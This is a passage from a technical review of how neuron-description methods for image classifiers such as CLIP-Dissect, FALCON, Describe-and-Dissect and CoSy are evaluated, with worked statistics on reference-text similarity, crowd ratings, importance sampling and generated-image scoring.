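Bai and colleagues attribute the result to noise and disagreement in the annotations, and a toy model shows how that can happen. In the model, each text is a vector of length 1, and each annotation is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one of size a that nearly all descriptions of neurons share, one of size b that is specific to the neuron, and one that reflects the worker's choice of words. Two annotations of the same neuron match only in the first two parts, so their similarity averages a² + b². A constant text consisting only of the shared part has similarity a with every annotation.

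The mpnet column fits a = 0.25 and a² + b² = 0.12, so in this model the constant text scores about twice as high as a careful fourth annotator would. Specific wording raises the score if the annotator noticed and named the same thing, but otherwise it moves the text away from the reference, a risk that vague wording avoids. A specific description could still score higher than the constant text, up to √(a² + b²) = 0.35, but only by capturing what all the annotators had in common without adding quirks of its own.

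WPMI subtracts λ log p(d), which lowers the score of generic descriptions that would fit many neurons. BERTScore and cosine similarity have no such penalty, so the evaluation of MILAN rewards the kind of description that MILAN's own objective penalizes.

### How CLIP-Dissect matches neurons to words

CLIP-Dissect needs no human descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng use CLIP to turn every probing image and every word on the list into a vector. The inner product of an image's vector and a word's vector measures how well the two match, and these products form a matrix with one row per image and one column per word. They then record the neuron's activation on each image and choose the word whose column best fits those activations.

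The result depends heavily on how the program measures fit. Plain cosine similarity does badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng therefore adapted WPMI. Let p(t | x) be the probability CLIP assigns to the word t, among the words in the list, for an image x. WPMI adds up log p(t | x) over the images that most activate the neuron and subtracts λ log p(t). The term p(t) is an average over the other neurons in the layer, so a word scores lower if it suits many neurons.

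This requires deciding how many images count as "most activating", and the right number may vary from neuron to neuron. SoftWPMI gives each image a weight w(x), the probability that it belongs in the set, and replaces the first term with

Σₓ log(1 + w(x) × (p(t | x) − 1))

An image with w = 0 contributes log 1 = 0, and one with w = 1 contributes log p(t | x), as in WPMI. Oikarinen and Weng let w fall from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth and set it to 0 for the rest, with λ = 1. These weights are close to ordinary 0-or-1 membership, but because they stay below 1, they limit how much a single odd image can lower a word's score. If a word doesn't fit the strongest image at all, the term is log 0.002, or about −6.2, and for the hundredth image it is about −3.5. In WPMI the same term has no lower limit, so one mismatch could rule out a good word.

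Because the words and the probing images are independent, CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name things that the images don't show. Using the CIFAR-100 training images, which include no dogs or birds, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified the neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A method based on IoU could not do this, because the IoU of a concept that never appears is zero.

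CLIP-Dissect also makes characteristic mistakes, because averaging the activation map discards location and because CLIP associates things that tend to occur together. It labeled an early-layer neuron "zebra" when the neuron probably detects stripes, and it entirely missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds.

### Class names as the right answers

Oikarinen and Weng tested these labels on the last layer of a classifier. For the neuron that stands for "sea lion", the right description is "sea lion". They measured the cosine similarity between class name and description, using the CLIP and mpnet encoders. These are the averages for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

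| Method | Probing images | Candidate words | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden labels | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | No list | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.746 | 0.416 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | CIFAR-100 | 20,000 words | 0.730 | 0.366 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | The 1,000 class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

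Even poor descriptions get CLIP similarities around 0.7, so a score of 0.69 doesn't mean that a label is 69% right. The mpnet column separates the methods more clearly. The word list matters as much as the method. Going from 3,000 words to 20,000 raises the mpnet similarity by 0.11, and adding the answers to the list raises it by another 0.45.

Accuracy, the share of neurons given exactly the right class name, is easier to interpret, but it applies only when that name is on the list. Choosing among the 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect was right for 95.0% of the neurons with SoftWPMI, 87.0% with WPMI and 15.9% with plain cosine similarity. Using CIFAR-100 as the probing dataset cut SoftWPMI's accuracy to 46.2%. On a scene network, Oikarinen and Weng gave CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection the same images and labels from Broden, and scored the 267 classes whose names were among the labels.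 CLIP-Dissect named 58.1% correctly and Network Dissection 43.8%, even though only Network Dissection used the annotations. This is the fairest of the comparisons, because both methods chose from the same list.

The 95% probably overstates CLIP-Dissect's performance somewhat, because Oikarinen and Weng chose SoftWPMI over the alternatives for its results on this same layer. Bai and colleagues left Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect out of their own final-layer comparison because, they argue, a word list may contain the class name or something close to it, which is unfair to methods that generate free text. In that comparison, Describe-and-Dissect beat MILAN, with an mpnet similarity of 0.459 against 0.279. Its score is still below the 0.526 for CLIP-Dissect with common English words, although human raters preferred Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions of hidden neurons. A test on the final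 layer can therefore rank two methods differently from a test on hidden layers.

### Objections to reference texts

Oikarinen and colleagues object that comparing texts assumes there is a single correct text for each neuron and a way of finding it. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, or to a graphical pattern that has no name. Hernandez and colleagues show a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description missed the cupcakes. If an annotator also wrote only "dog faces", the score would favour descriptions with the same omission. Similar texts can also describe different images. "Cat" and "dog" are close in meaning, but hardly any photographs that fit one also fit the other.

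Kopf and colleagues point out a further limitation of human references. The annotators see only the images with the highest activations, such as the top 15, so the comparison tests whether a description suits those images, which may not be typical of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng saw this in their own results, where the labels suited images from the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but many images from the top 1% and top 5% were only loosely related to the labels.

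Class names avoid that problem because they don't depend on which images people looked at. But Kopf and colleagues note that the test covers only output neurons and fixed labels. Training pushes output neurons, but not hidden ones, towards one concept with a short English name. A method that returns a single noun therefore has an advantage on the output layer that may disappear on other layers. Class names can also be incomplete. "Carton" leaves out part of what activates its output neuron, because one of the main contributors to that neuron is a unit that Bykov and colleagues suspected of detecting Chinese watermarks.

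Even so, the final-layer test is worth keeping, because the final layer is the only part of an ordinary classifier where the right answer is known without annotation. The test takes almost no effort and covers every output neuron. A method also can't score well by giving every neuron the same description. "Depictions" would have an accuracy of zero, and repeating a real class name would be right for only one neuron in 1,000. The test works best as a minimum requirement, since there is little reason to trust a method on other neurons if it can't name one that was trained to detect a single nameable thing. It compares methods fairly only if they use the same probing images and word list, as on the scene network.

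Oikarinen and Weng also tried to extend the idea to the second-to-last layer. For each image, they took the neuron in that layer that contributed most to the network's prediction, and guessed the class whose name was closest to the neuron's description. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions gave the right class for 10.3% of images, Network Dissection's for 3.4% and MILAN's for 2.3%. High figures are unlikely on this test because the top-contributing neuron often detects something other than the class itself, such as a typical background. An accurate description of such a neuron would count as a failure, so the ranking of the methods is informative only if enough of these neurons represent something close to a class.

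## Human ratings of whether a description fits

Hidden neurons have no class name to serve as the right answer, so researchers usually ask people to judge the descriptions. In the typical study, a crowd worker looks at the images that activate a neuron most, reads one or more descriptions, and either rates how well each one fits or picks the best. Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels with a study of this kind. These studies need no reference text, so a good description doesn't score lower for using words that no annotator thought of.

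### FALCON

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, introduced FALCON, which describes a neuron with a short list of words. The program works as follows:

1. Collect the probing images whose activation exceeds a threshold, and crop each one to the region that contributes most to the activation. A neuron with ten such images or fewer gets no description.
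2. Use CLIP to find the five captions that best match each crop, out of a very large caption collection called LAION-400M.
3. Score every noun, adjective and verb in those captions. For each crop, take the highest CLIP similarity among the captions that contain the word, or 0 if none does, and average over the crops.
4. Find images that resemble the first group on all the other neurons of the layer but activate this one less than average. Extract words from these images too, and delete them from the list.

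For one neuron, the captions produced "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded" (a komondor is a dog with a corded coat). "White" and "dog" also fit the images from step 4, so FALCON dropped them and kept the other four words.

Kalibhat and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In both, workers saw the strongly activating crops next to the weakly activating images from step 4. The first study covered 600 words, six per neuron. Three workers judged whether each word related to the strongly activating crops and not to the weakly activating images. A word counted as relevant if at least two of the three judged it so, and 84% of all the words and 95% of the top-ranked ones did. The workers' choices overlapped by 79% on average.

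The paper also reports a recall of about 0.85 for the top five words. This is the share of accepted words that ranked among the first five of the six, whereas NeuronEval's recall counts images. The figure would have been 5/6, or 0.83, if workers had accepted every word, so it does not reflect concepts that FALCON missed.

In the second study, workers picked the best description of 115 neurons from the output of three methods. They chose FALCON 86.4% of the time, MILAN 13.5% and Network Dissection 0.1%. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the set-up gave FALCON two advantages. First, FALCON describes only neurons with enough strongly activating images, roughly 20% of a layer, and these are likely to have the clearest themes. Kopf and colleagues therefore computed FALCON's CoSy scores both with and without this filter. Second, FALCON had removed words that fitted weakly activating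 images, and workers judged all three descriptions against weakly activating images, which the other two methods had never used.

### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues relied on ratings to compare methods on hidden layers because the single word "depictions" had outscored every real method on MILANNOTATIONS. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, writes phrases instead of word lists. It first adds crops of strongly activating regions to the probing dataset, so that descriptions can reflect details as well as whole scenes. BLIP, a captioning model, then describes the images that activate the neuron most strongly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo writes five candidate descriptions based on what the captions have in common.

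To choose among the candidates, the program uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to make ten pictures of each, then runs all fifty through the network. It gives higher scores to candidates whose pictures activate the neuron more strongly and, as measured by CLIP, more closely resemble the real images. For one neuron, this step replaced "visual elements" with "colorful festive settings". In a test on 200 neurons, it raised the average human rating only slightly, from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5.

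The main study covered 800 randomly chosen neurons from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 from a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, spread evenly over four layers of each network. Three workers judged each neuron. They saw its ten most activating images and four descriptions, one from each method, and answered the question "Does description accurately describe most of the above 10 images?" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then picked the best of the four:

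| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Picked as best, ResNet-50 | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Picked as best, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

The standard errors of the mean ratings are at most 0.06, so the lead of Describe-and-Dissect is well beyond sampling noise.

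However, many of the raters were careless. Bai and colleagues discarded a response if the worker picked as best a description they hadn't given their highest rating. This left only 1,744 of the 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of the 600 for ResNet-18, although the study admitted only workers with approval rates above 98%. Someone who clicked at random would pass this check about 36% of the time, so some careless responses probably remain. Such noise pulls the four methods' ratings closer together, so it can't have produced the lead.

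The choice of images could account for part of the difference in ratings. Bai and colleagues showed workers the images that their own procedure selected, ranked by average activation. They acknowledge that ranking by the highest activation anywhere in the image would probably have suited MILAN better. The probing dataset and the decision not to highlight the active regions may also have affected the ratings, and Bai and colleagues advise taking such comparisons "with a grain of salt".

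### What the raters never see

Suppose that a probing dataset has 50,000 images, of which 20,000 show animals and 6,000 of those show dogs. A neuron activates on all the dogs and on nothing else. The ten images on the worker's screen are then all dogs, and both "animal" and "dog" accurately describe every one. The worker never sees the 14,000 other animals that don't activate the neuron, so they can't tell from the screen that "animal" is too broad. Across the whole dataset, "animal" has a precision of 6,000/20,000 = 0.30 and a correlation with the neuron of 0.45, while "dog" scores 1 on both.

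This design therefore measures only recall, which also fails a formal test in NeuronEval, and only for the strongest activations. If a dog neuron's top ten images all happened to be poodles, workers would accept "poodle" too, even though it misses thousands of other dogs. Asking for the best description makes vague answers less likely to win, because most people who see ten dogs will prefer "dog" to "animal". But they'll have the same preference if the neuron responds to all animals and its ten strongest images happen to be dogs.

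FALCON's studies partly address this problem by showing workers weakly activating images. A worker who sees that other white dogs activate the komondor neuron only weakly can reject "dog" as its description. But FALCON picks these images because they resemble the most strongly activating ones, so they can't be used to estimate how often a description is wrong across the whole dataset.

### Estimating a correlation from a sample

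Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, changed the task so that human ratings could yield a correlation over all the probing images. They later revised the work for a 2026 conference as *Beyond Top Activations*. Workers see 15 images and one description, with an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle". Workers don't need to know anything about the neuron. Their answers fill in the concept vector, which a program compares with the activation vector.

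Rating every image this way would be very expensive. A task of 15 images costs $0.06, including fees, so one rating costs $0.004. Having three people rate all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost $600 for one description of one neuron.

Rating a random sample is cheaper but fails for rare concepts. Each ImageNet class has only 50 of the 50,000 images, so a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of including none from a given class. The correlation can't be computed if no image shows the concept.

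Importance sampling addresses this by drawing useful images more often and then correcting for having done so. The correlation is an average over all n images of

hᵢ = (aᵢ − mean(a)) (cᵢ − mean(c)) / (sd(a) × sd(c))

where sd is the standard deviation. If the program draws image i with probability qᵢ, where uniform sampling would use 1/n, it gives that image the weight

wᵢ = (1/n) / qᵢ

and estimates the correlation from s drawn images as

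r ≈ (1/s) Σ wᵢ hᵢ

The means and standard deviations inside hᵢ need the same weights. An image that the program was ten times as likely to draw then counts a tenth as much, which cancels out its over-representation.

The estimate varies least when qᵢ is proportional to the size of hᵢ, which is largest for images that both activate the neuron strongly and show the concept. Because cᵢ is unknown until the workers answer, Oikarinen and colleagues substitute a guess from SigLIP, which, like CLIP, scores how well a text matches an image. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise, but the weights still correct for the uneven sampling.

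Here is a small example with invented numbers. A dataset has 1,000 images. A neuron activates equally on 20 of them and not at all on the rest, and 10 of those 20 are the only images that show the concept. The true correlation is 0.70. The program draws 40 images, 20 from the active group and 20 from the other 980:

- An active image has qᵢ = 0.5/20 = 0.025 and a weight of 0.001/0.025 = 0.04.
- Any other image has qᵢ = 0.5/980 ≈ 0.00051 and a weight of 1.96.

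Workers find the concept in 10 of the 40 images. Weighting the images gives the correct share of the dataset containing the concept, (10 × 0.04)/40 = 1%, and the correct correlation, 0.70. Without weights, the estimates would be 25% and 0.58.

A single mistake can also change the estimate considerably. In the same example, if a worker wrongly ticks one of the 20 inactive images, that answer has a weight of 1.96, the concept's estimated share rises to 5.9%, and the correlation drops to 0.27. The 2026 version reduces the effect of such mistakes by drawing a fifth of the images uniformly, which keeps every weight at 5 or below, but the problem remains because workers make many of them.

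### Pooling noisy ratings

In their first validation study, Oikarinen and colleagues compared workers' answers with ImageNet's own labels and found an error rate of 13%. That would be tolerable for a common concept but not for a rare one. If a class has 50 images among 50,000 and one worker rates each image, workers would correctly mark about 44 images as belonging to the class and wrongly mark about 6,500.

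Averaging several ratings or taking a majority vote helps, but both ignore how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead. Let π be the prior probability that the image shows the concept, and η the probability that a worker gets an image wrong. After the ratings are in, the odds that the concept is present are

odds = π/(1 − π) × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes votes − no votes)

and the probability is odds/(1 + odds). With η = 0.13, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 6.7 and each "no" divides them by 6.7. The result goes into the concept vector in place of a plain 0 or 1.

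They tried two kinds of prior. One is the same for every image, such as 0.01. Two "yes" votes then raise the probability only to 0.31, because the concept is so rare that the votes are still more likely to be mistaken than correct. The other prior is SigLIP's estimate for the particular image. If SigLIP gives 0.5, the same two votes raise the probability to 0.98. If it gives 0.001, the lowest value allowed, they raise it to only 0.04. When two workers disagree, their votes cancel, leaving SigLIP's estimate. The result with this prior therefore combines human and machine judgment, and SigLIP's estimate can outweigh the votes of two workers who agree.

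### How much the two techniques save

Oikarinen and colleagues measured the savings on neurons for which they already knew the right correlation. They described each neuron in the last block of a ResNet-50 with the ImageNet class or broader category that correlated best with its activations, according to the dataset's full labels. They then measured the percentage error in estimates of that correlation made from fewer ratings. One test was a simulation in which they could flip 13% of the labels at random to imitate careless workers. The other used five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard" and collected nine ratings from real workers for each of 300 images per neuron.

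Importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer images than uniform sampling to reach the same error. Pooling with the SigLIP prior cut the cost by a further factor of about five. With the fixed prior, Bayes' rule did only about as well as a majority vote, so most of that saving comes from the information about the images that SigLIP provides. The full study used 90 images and two workers per image, which cost $0.72 per description. At that budget, the average error in the test with real workers was about 12% with the SigLIP prior and 16% with the fixed one.

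The 2026 version reports smaller savings of about 13 times from sampling and three times from pooling, or roughly 40 times combined. It also estimates the workers' error rate at 23%, based on ten neurons with 600 images each. These later figures are the ones to use because they are based on more data. However, the neurons were still chosen for their match to an ImageNet category, where SigLIP's guesses are likely to be good. The saving could be much smaller for a description like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

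### Five methods ranked by correlation

The 2025 study compared five methods on 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. Rating the resulting 1,000 descriptions cost $720. One of the methods, Linear Explanations (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but this study limited each method to one concept. Another, MAIA, uses a language model that runs experiments on a neuron before describing it.

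The table shows the mean correlations and their standard errors for both ways of pooling the ratings:

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 ± 0.011 | 0.211 ± 0.010 | 0.151 ± 0.018 | 0.238 ± 0.022 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 ± 0.013 | 0.182 ± 0.010 | 0.123 ± 0.016 | 0.186 ± 0.020 |
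| MAIA | 0.122 ± 0.013 | 0.131 ± 0.009 | 0.094 ± 0.017 | 0.152 ± 0.021 |
| INVERT | 0.126 ± 0.009 | 0.164 ± 0.006 | 0.077 ± 0.016 | 0.121 ± 0.021 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 ± 0.013 | 0.166 ± 0.011 | 0.067 ± 0.015 | 0.090 ± 0.017 |

Linear Explanations ranks first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. Describe-and-Dissect ranks last on the vision transformer, although it easily beat CLIP-Dissect when workers looked at the ten strongest images. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the methods based on language models produce descriptions that fit the strongest images too narrowly and vary more in quality from neuron to neuron. Those methods are also slow. Describing the whole ResNet-50 layer takes about 5 minutes with CLIP-Dissect, 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect and 255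 hours with MAIA.

The lead of Linear Explanations is less secure than its four first places suggest. The version tested learns its descriptions from SigLIP's labels, and SigLIP also guides the sampling and supplies one of the priors. With the fixed prior, which removes one of these links, the lead over the runner-up shrinks to between 0.02 and 0.03, only slightly more than the uncertainty in the difference. Because the methods described the same neurons, a paired comparison might be more decisive. Members of the team had also developed three of the five methods, including Linear Explanations. However, the 2026 version of the paper repeated the study with 180 images and three workers per image, for $2,160, and Linear Explanations again did best overall.

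The correlations are low for every method, with the best around 0.2. One reason is that a single concept can't capture a neuron that responds to several things. When SigLIP replaced the workers, letting Linear Explanations use an average of 1.8 concepts per neuron raised its correlation on the vision transformer from 0.297 to 0.349.

The study can't rank MILAN or Network Dissection, because the team first screened the methods with SigLIP and had people rate only five. Network Dissection might do better on early layers or on networks trained to recognise scenes, because Broden's labels suit those better.

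### What people can settle, and where they go wrong

People can judge whether almost any text fits an image, including text about patterns and textures that models like CLIP recognise poorly. Their mistakes are also unlikely to match CLIP's or SigLIP's. If a method relies on SigLIP and SigLIP confuses two kinds of object, a score based on SigLIP will probably contain the same error, and only a judge independent of SigLIP can expose it. People can also tell whether a description means anything to a reader, which no overlap score measures.

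In the 2025 study, however, human ratings barely changed the ranking that SigLIP produced alone. On the vision transformer, the five methods ranked in the same order with either prior. On ResNet-50 with the fixed prior, Describe-and-Dissect moved from fourth place to second, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was well within the error. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that a purely SigLIP-based evaluation has about 15% more error than the human study. Human ratings may therefore add little to rankings of methods on ImageNet classifiers. They should matter more for unusual images or abstract descriptions, where nobody has checked SigLIP as thoroughly.

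Crowd workers are least reliable when a description requires specialist knowledge. They were told to look up "ground beetle" if they didn't know the term, but a photograph found online won't enable them to tell it from other beetles, and they are paid for about 15 seconds of work per 15 images. Workers who can't recognise a concept will tick the wrong images, which lowers the correlation for a correct but technical description more than for a plain one. Oikarinen and colleagues expect this to favour simpler descriptions and recommend expert raters for specialised subjects. Pooling more votes won't solve the problem, because the formula relies on workers' errors being independent, and people who have never heard of a ground beetle will tend to make the same mistake.

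## How CoSy scores a description with generated images

CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, generates images from a description, which avoids having to decide which existing photographs match it. Annotators, raters and models such as SigLIP all make mistakes when deciding, for example, which photographs show a ground beetle. With CoSy, researchers can test any text that works as a prompt, without first collecting annotations, reference texts or ratings.

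### The procedure

The method of Kopf and colleagues has three steps:

1. Put the description into a prompt and have a text-to-image model generate m images from it.
2. Run the network on these images and on n control images, which are natural photographs of many different things. Record the neuron's activation on each image, averaging the activation map if there is one.
3. Compare the two lists of activations.

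By default, CoSy generates 50 images per description with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a freely available model. The prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description. The control images come from the validation set of the dataset the network was trained on. For an ImageNet network, these are 50,000 photographs.

In NeuronEval's terms, CoSy assigns a 1 in the concept vector to every generated image and a 0 to every control image. Both values are assumptions, since a generated image may not show the concept and a control photograph may show it. Mislabeled control images hardly matter when the concept is rare, but they can lower a correct description's score when it is broad. Suppose a neuron detects animals perfectly and 40% of the control images show animals. The generated animal images activate the neuron more strongly than the 60% of controls without animals, but they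 do so in only about half of the comparisons with controls that show animals, so the correct description gets an AUC of about 0.8.

### AUC and MAD

CoSy compares the lists in two ways. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the activations on the control images and b₁, …, bₘ the activations on the generated ones. AUC is again the share of pairs won by the image of the concept, here a generated one:

AUC = (number of pairs with aᵢ < bⱼ) / (n × m)

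MAD, the mean activation difference, measures how far apart the averages are, in units of the controls' standard deviation:

MAD = (mean(b) − mean(a)) / sd(a)

sd(a) = √( Σ (aᵢ − mean(a))² / (n − 1) )

In an invented example, four control images have activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two generated images have activations of 0.5 and 0.9. Pairing each generated image with each control gives eight pairs. The first generated image activates the neuron more than three of the controls do, and the second more than all four, so AUC = 7/8. The mean activation is 0.3 for the controls and 0.7 for the generated images. The squared deviations of the controls add up to 0.14, so sd(a) = √(0.14/3) ≈ 0.216 and MAD = 0.4/0.216 ≈ 1.85.

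AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so one outlier image can't distort it much. If the second generated image had an activation of 9 instead of 0.9, AUC would still be 7/8, but MAD would rise to 20.6. However, AUC can't distinguish between two good descriptions when nearly all their images activate the neuron more than nearly all the control images do. *LINE* reports that this happens often.

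MAD has no such upper limit. For a single neuron, mean(a) and sd(a) don't depend on the description, so ranking descriptions by MAD is the same as ranking them by the average activation of their generated images. Dividing by sd(a) matters when averaging over neurons, because some neurons have much larger activations than others. But scores still aren't comparable between networks. In the tests below, correct class names average a MAD of 6.46 on one network and 13.12 on another.

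### Whether the generated images look like photographs

Kopf and colleagues first compared generated images with natural ones. They picked 50 ImageNet classes at random and generated 50 images of each, using five prompts and two generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade. They then used CLIP to turn the images into vectors and measured the cosine similarity between generated and natural images of the same class. They did the same for 50 classes of Places365:

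| Prompt | ImageNet, SDXL | ImageNet, Stable Cascade | Places365, SDXL | Places365, Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a …" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "a painting of …" | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| "photo of …" | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "realistic photo of …" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of …" | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

On this basis they chose SDXL with the close-up prompt for networks trained on ImageNet and "photo of" for networks trained on Places365. Painting prompts score clearly worse, but the winning prompts lead by only 0.01, while the standard deviations are about 0.08. On ImageNet, a second measure, Euclidean distance, slightly favoured "photo of" over the close-up. The choice also assumes that the dataset determines what the neurons respond to. But a network trained on scenes can contain neurons that detect objects, such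 as the airplane neuron Bau and colleagues found, and a close-up might suit those better.

It is hard to say whether 0.72 is high, because the comparison doesn't include the similarity between two photographs of the same class or of different classes. Two SDXL images from the close-up prompt have an average similarity of 0.89, and two from Stable Cascade 0.94, so generated images of a concept are much more like each other than like photographs of it. The close-up prompt also gave the least varied SDXL images of the five prompts on ImageNet. Fifty such images cover fewer views of an object than fifty photographs would.

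Generated images may also represent broad terms poorly. Kopf and colleagues generated 50 images each of "ladybug", "pug", and every broader term above them in WordNet, up to "entity". They found no relation between how broad a term was and how much its images resembled one another. Real photographs of animals vary far more than photographs of pugs. If generated images of animals don't, they are a poor sample of what "animal" covers, and a neuron's response to them is weak evidence about animals in general. However, the experiment covered only two chains of terms, and Kopf and colleagues suspect that the generator's settings affect variety more than the prompt does.

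### Whether networks respond to them like photographs

Kopf and colleagues next compared activations in four ImageNet classifiers (ResNet18, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet and ViT-B/16). For each network, they picked 50 classes at random, generated 50 images per class, and recorded how strongly the class's output neuron responded to these images and to photographs of the same class. In all four networks, the median response was slightly higher for the generated images than for the photographs. For the "coffee mug" neuron in ResNet18, the two sets of activations overlapped heavily.

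They consider the difference small because zero lies within one standard deviation of the results, which is a lenient criterion. With 50 classes, an average shift of half a standard deviation would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero, far too large to be chance. A shift that raised every description's score equally would be harmless because it wouldn't change the ranking. It would be more serious if generated images raised activations for only some kinds of concept, and an average over 50 classes could easily hide that.

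*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) gives indirect evidence of how much generated and natural images can differ. A ResNet-50 trained only on SDXL images correctly classified 83.2% of new SDXL images but only 30.5% of real photographs, compared with 73.0% for one trained on photographs. With FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, the figures were 95.5% for generated images and 19.3% for photographs. These results don't contradict the check on the four classifiers, because CoSy instead shows generated images to a network trained on photographs. But they suggest that generated images leave out much of the variety in real ones, so a neuron could respond to all 50 generated pictures of a mug and still not to many photographs of mugs.

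### Correct names and random names

The most direct check also used output neurons. Kopf and colleagues scored 50 output neurons of each classifier twice, once with the correct class name and once with a randomly chosen one:

| Network | AUC, correct name | AUC, random name | MAD, correct name | MAD, random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
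| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The averages are about as good as they could be, but the AUCs of random names vary enough to call for caution with individual neurons. On ResNet18, their standard deviation is 0.21. If their distribution is roughly bell-shaped, about one random description in six gets an AUC above 0.68. An AUC of 0.7 for one neuron is therefore hardly evidence that its description is right, though an average of 0.7 over 50 neurons would be. MAD separates correct names from random ones much better. The average for correct names is about 8 standard deviations above the random average, compared with 2.4 for AUC.

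They repeated the test after removing photographs of the neuron's own class from the controls. The AUCs for correct names stayed the same to two decimal places, but MAD rose from 6.46 to 6.59 on ResNet18 and from 13.12 to 14.7 on ViT-B/16. Removing only 50 of 50,000 images probably had such a large effect because MAD divides by the standard deviation of the controls. If photographs of the class lie about 13 standard deviations above the mean, as the generated images do, those 50 account for roughly a sixth of the variance. MAD therefore depends on how many control images show the concept, even when very few do.

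To test whether chance in the image generation affects the scores, Kopf and colleagues also ran SDXL with ten random seeds for each of six classes. The average AUC was 0.9984 and barely varied between seeds. The least stable class was "beer bottle", with an average of 0.9919 and a standard deviation of 0.0038. But an AUC this close to its maximum of 1 has almost no room to vary. It remains unknown how stable the score is for a description with an AUC of 0.7, or how stable MAD scores are, which have no upper limit.

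Together, these checks show that CoSy can distinguish a correct name from an unrelated one when SDXL draws the named thing well. Choosing between real descriptions is usually harder because they tend to be similar, like "cup" and "coffee mug". A random class name is seldom that close to the correct one, so the checks don't show whether CoSy can detect a description that is slightly too broad or too narrow. Later tests found that it is particularly weak at detecting descriptions that are too narrow.

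### How much depends on the generator

The comparison of SDXL and Stable Cascade covered only how natural their images look. It didn't test whether the two generators would give the same descriptions the same scores. *LINE* offers some evidence on this, because the method itself uses a generator. It proposes descriptions, draws each one, and keeps the one whose images activate the neuron most. By default it draws with SDXL, as CoSy does. *LINE* also reports results for a version that draws with FLUX.1-dev while CoSy continues to use SDXL. These are averages over six networks, and the last row is the correlation between the neuron's activations and SigLIP's estimates of how well the description fits each photograph:

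| Measure | Search with SDXL | Search with FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| CoSy AUC | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| CoSy MAD | 3.71 | 3.41 |
| Correlation with SigLIP | 0.047 | 0.046 |

Both CoSy scores fell on all six networks. The correlation, which involves no generated images, rose on three and fell on three. The descriptions from the second search were therefore probably about as good as the first ones, and the lower CoSy scores reflect the loss of a shared generator. The drop is modest, and the FLUX version still had higher CoSy averages than the older methods. But the drop is as large as some of the gaps between methods, so anyone comparing methods should report which generator each one used.

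Each generator also has a recognisable style. In the examples shown in *LINE*, Stable Diffusion 1.5 tends to produce photorealistic images, while SDXL and especially FLUX produce more stylised, cinematic ones. If a neuron responds to dramatic lighting, almost any description could score highly when SDXL illustrates it with such lighting.

CoSy's code adds another source of variation. It doesn't generate new images for a description that already has them, and it doesn't reset the random seed between descriptions. The images and scores therefore change if the descriptions are reordered or if images are left over from another method. *LINE* warns that a series of CoSy evaluations may not be fully reproducible for this reason. The ten-seed check suggests that this variation has little effect on the scores of correct names, but it could explain small differences between mid-range scores.

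Generating the images also takes time. Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on three V100 graphics processors to make 50 images for each of three descriptions. At that rate, generating images for all 2,048 neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50 would take almost six days if every neuron had a different description. Newer hardware is faster, and neurons with the same description can share images. Crowd ratings at $0.72 per description would cost about $1,475 for the same layer, so CoSy's main advantage over human raters may be convenience more than price.

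### Descriptions that are hard to draw

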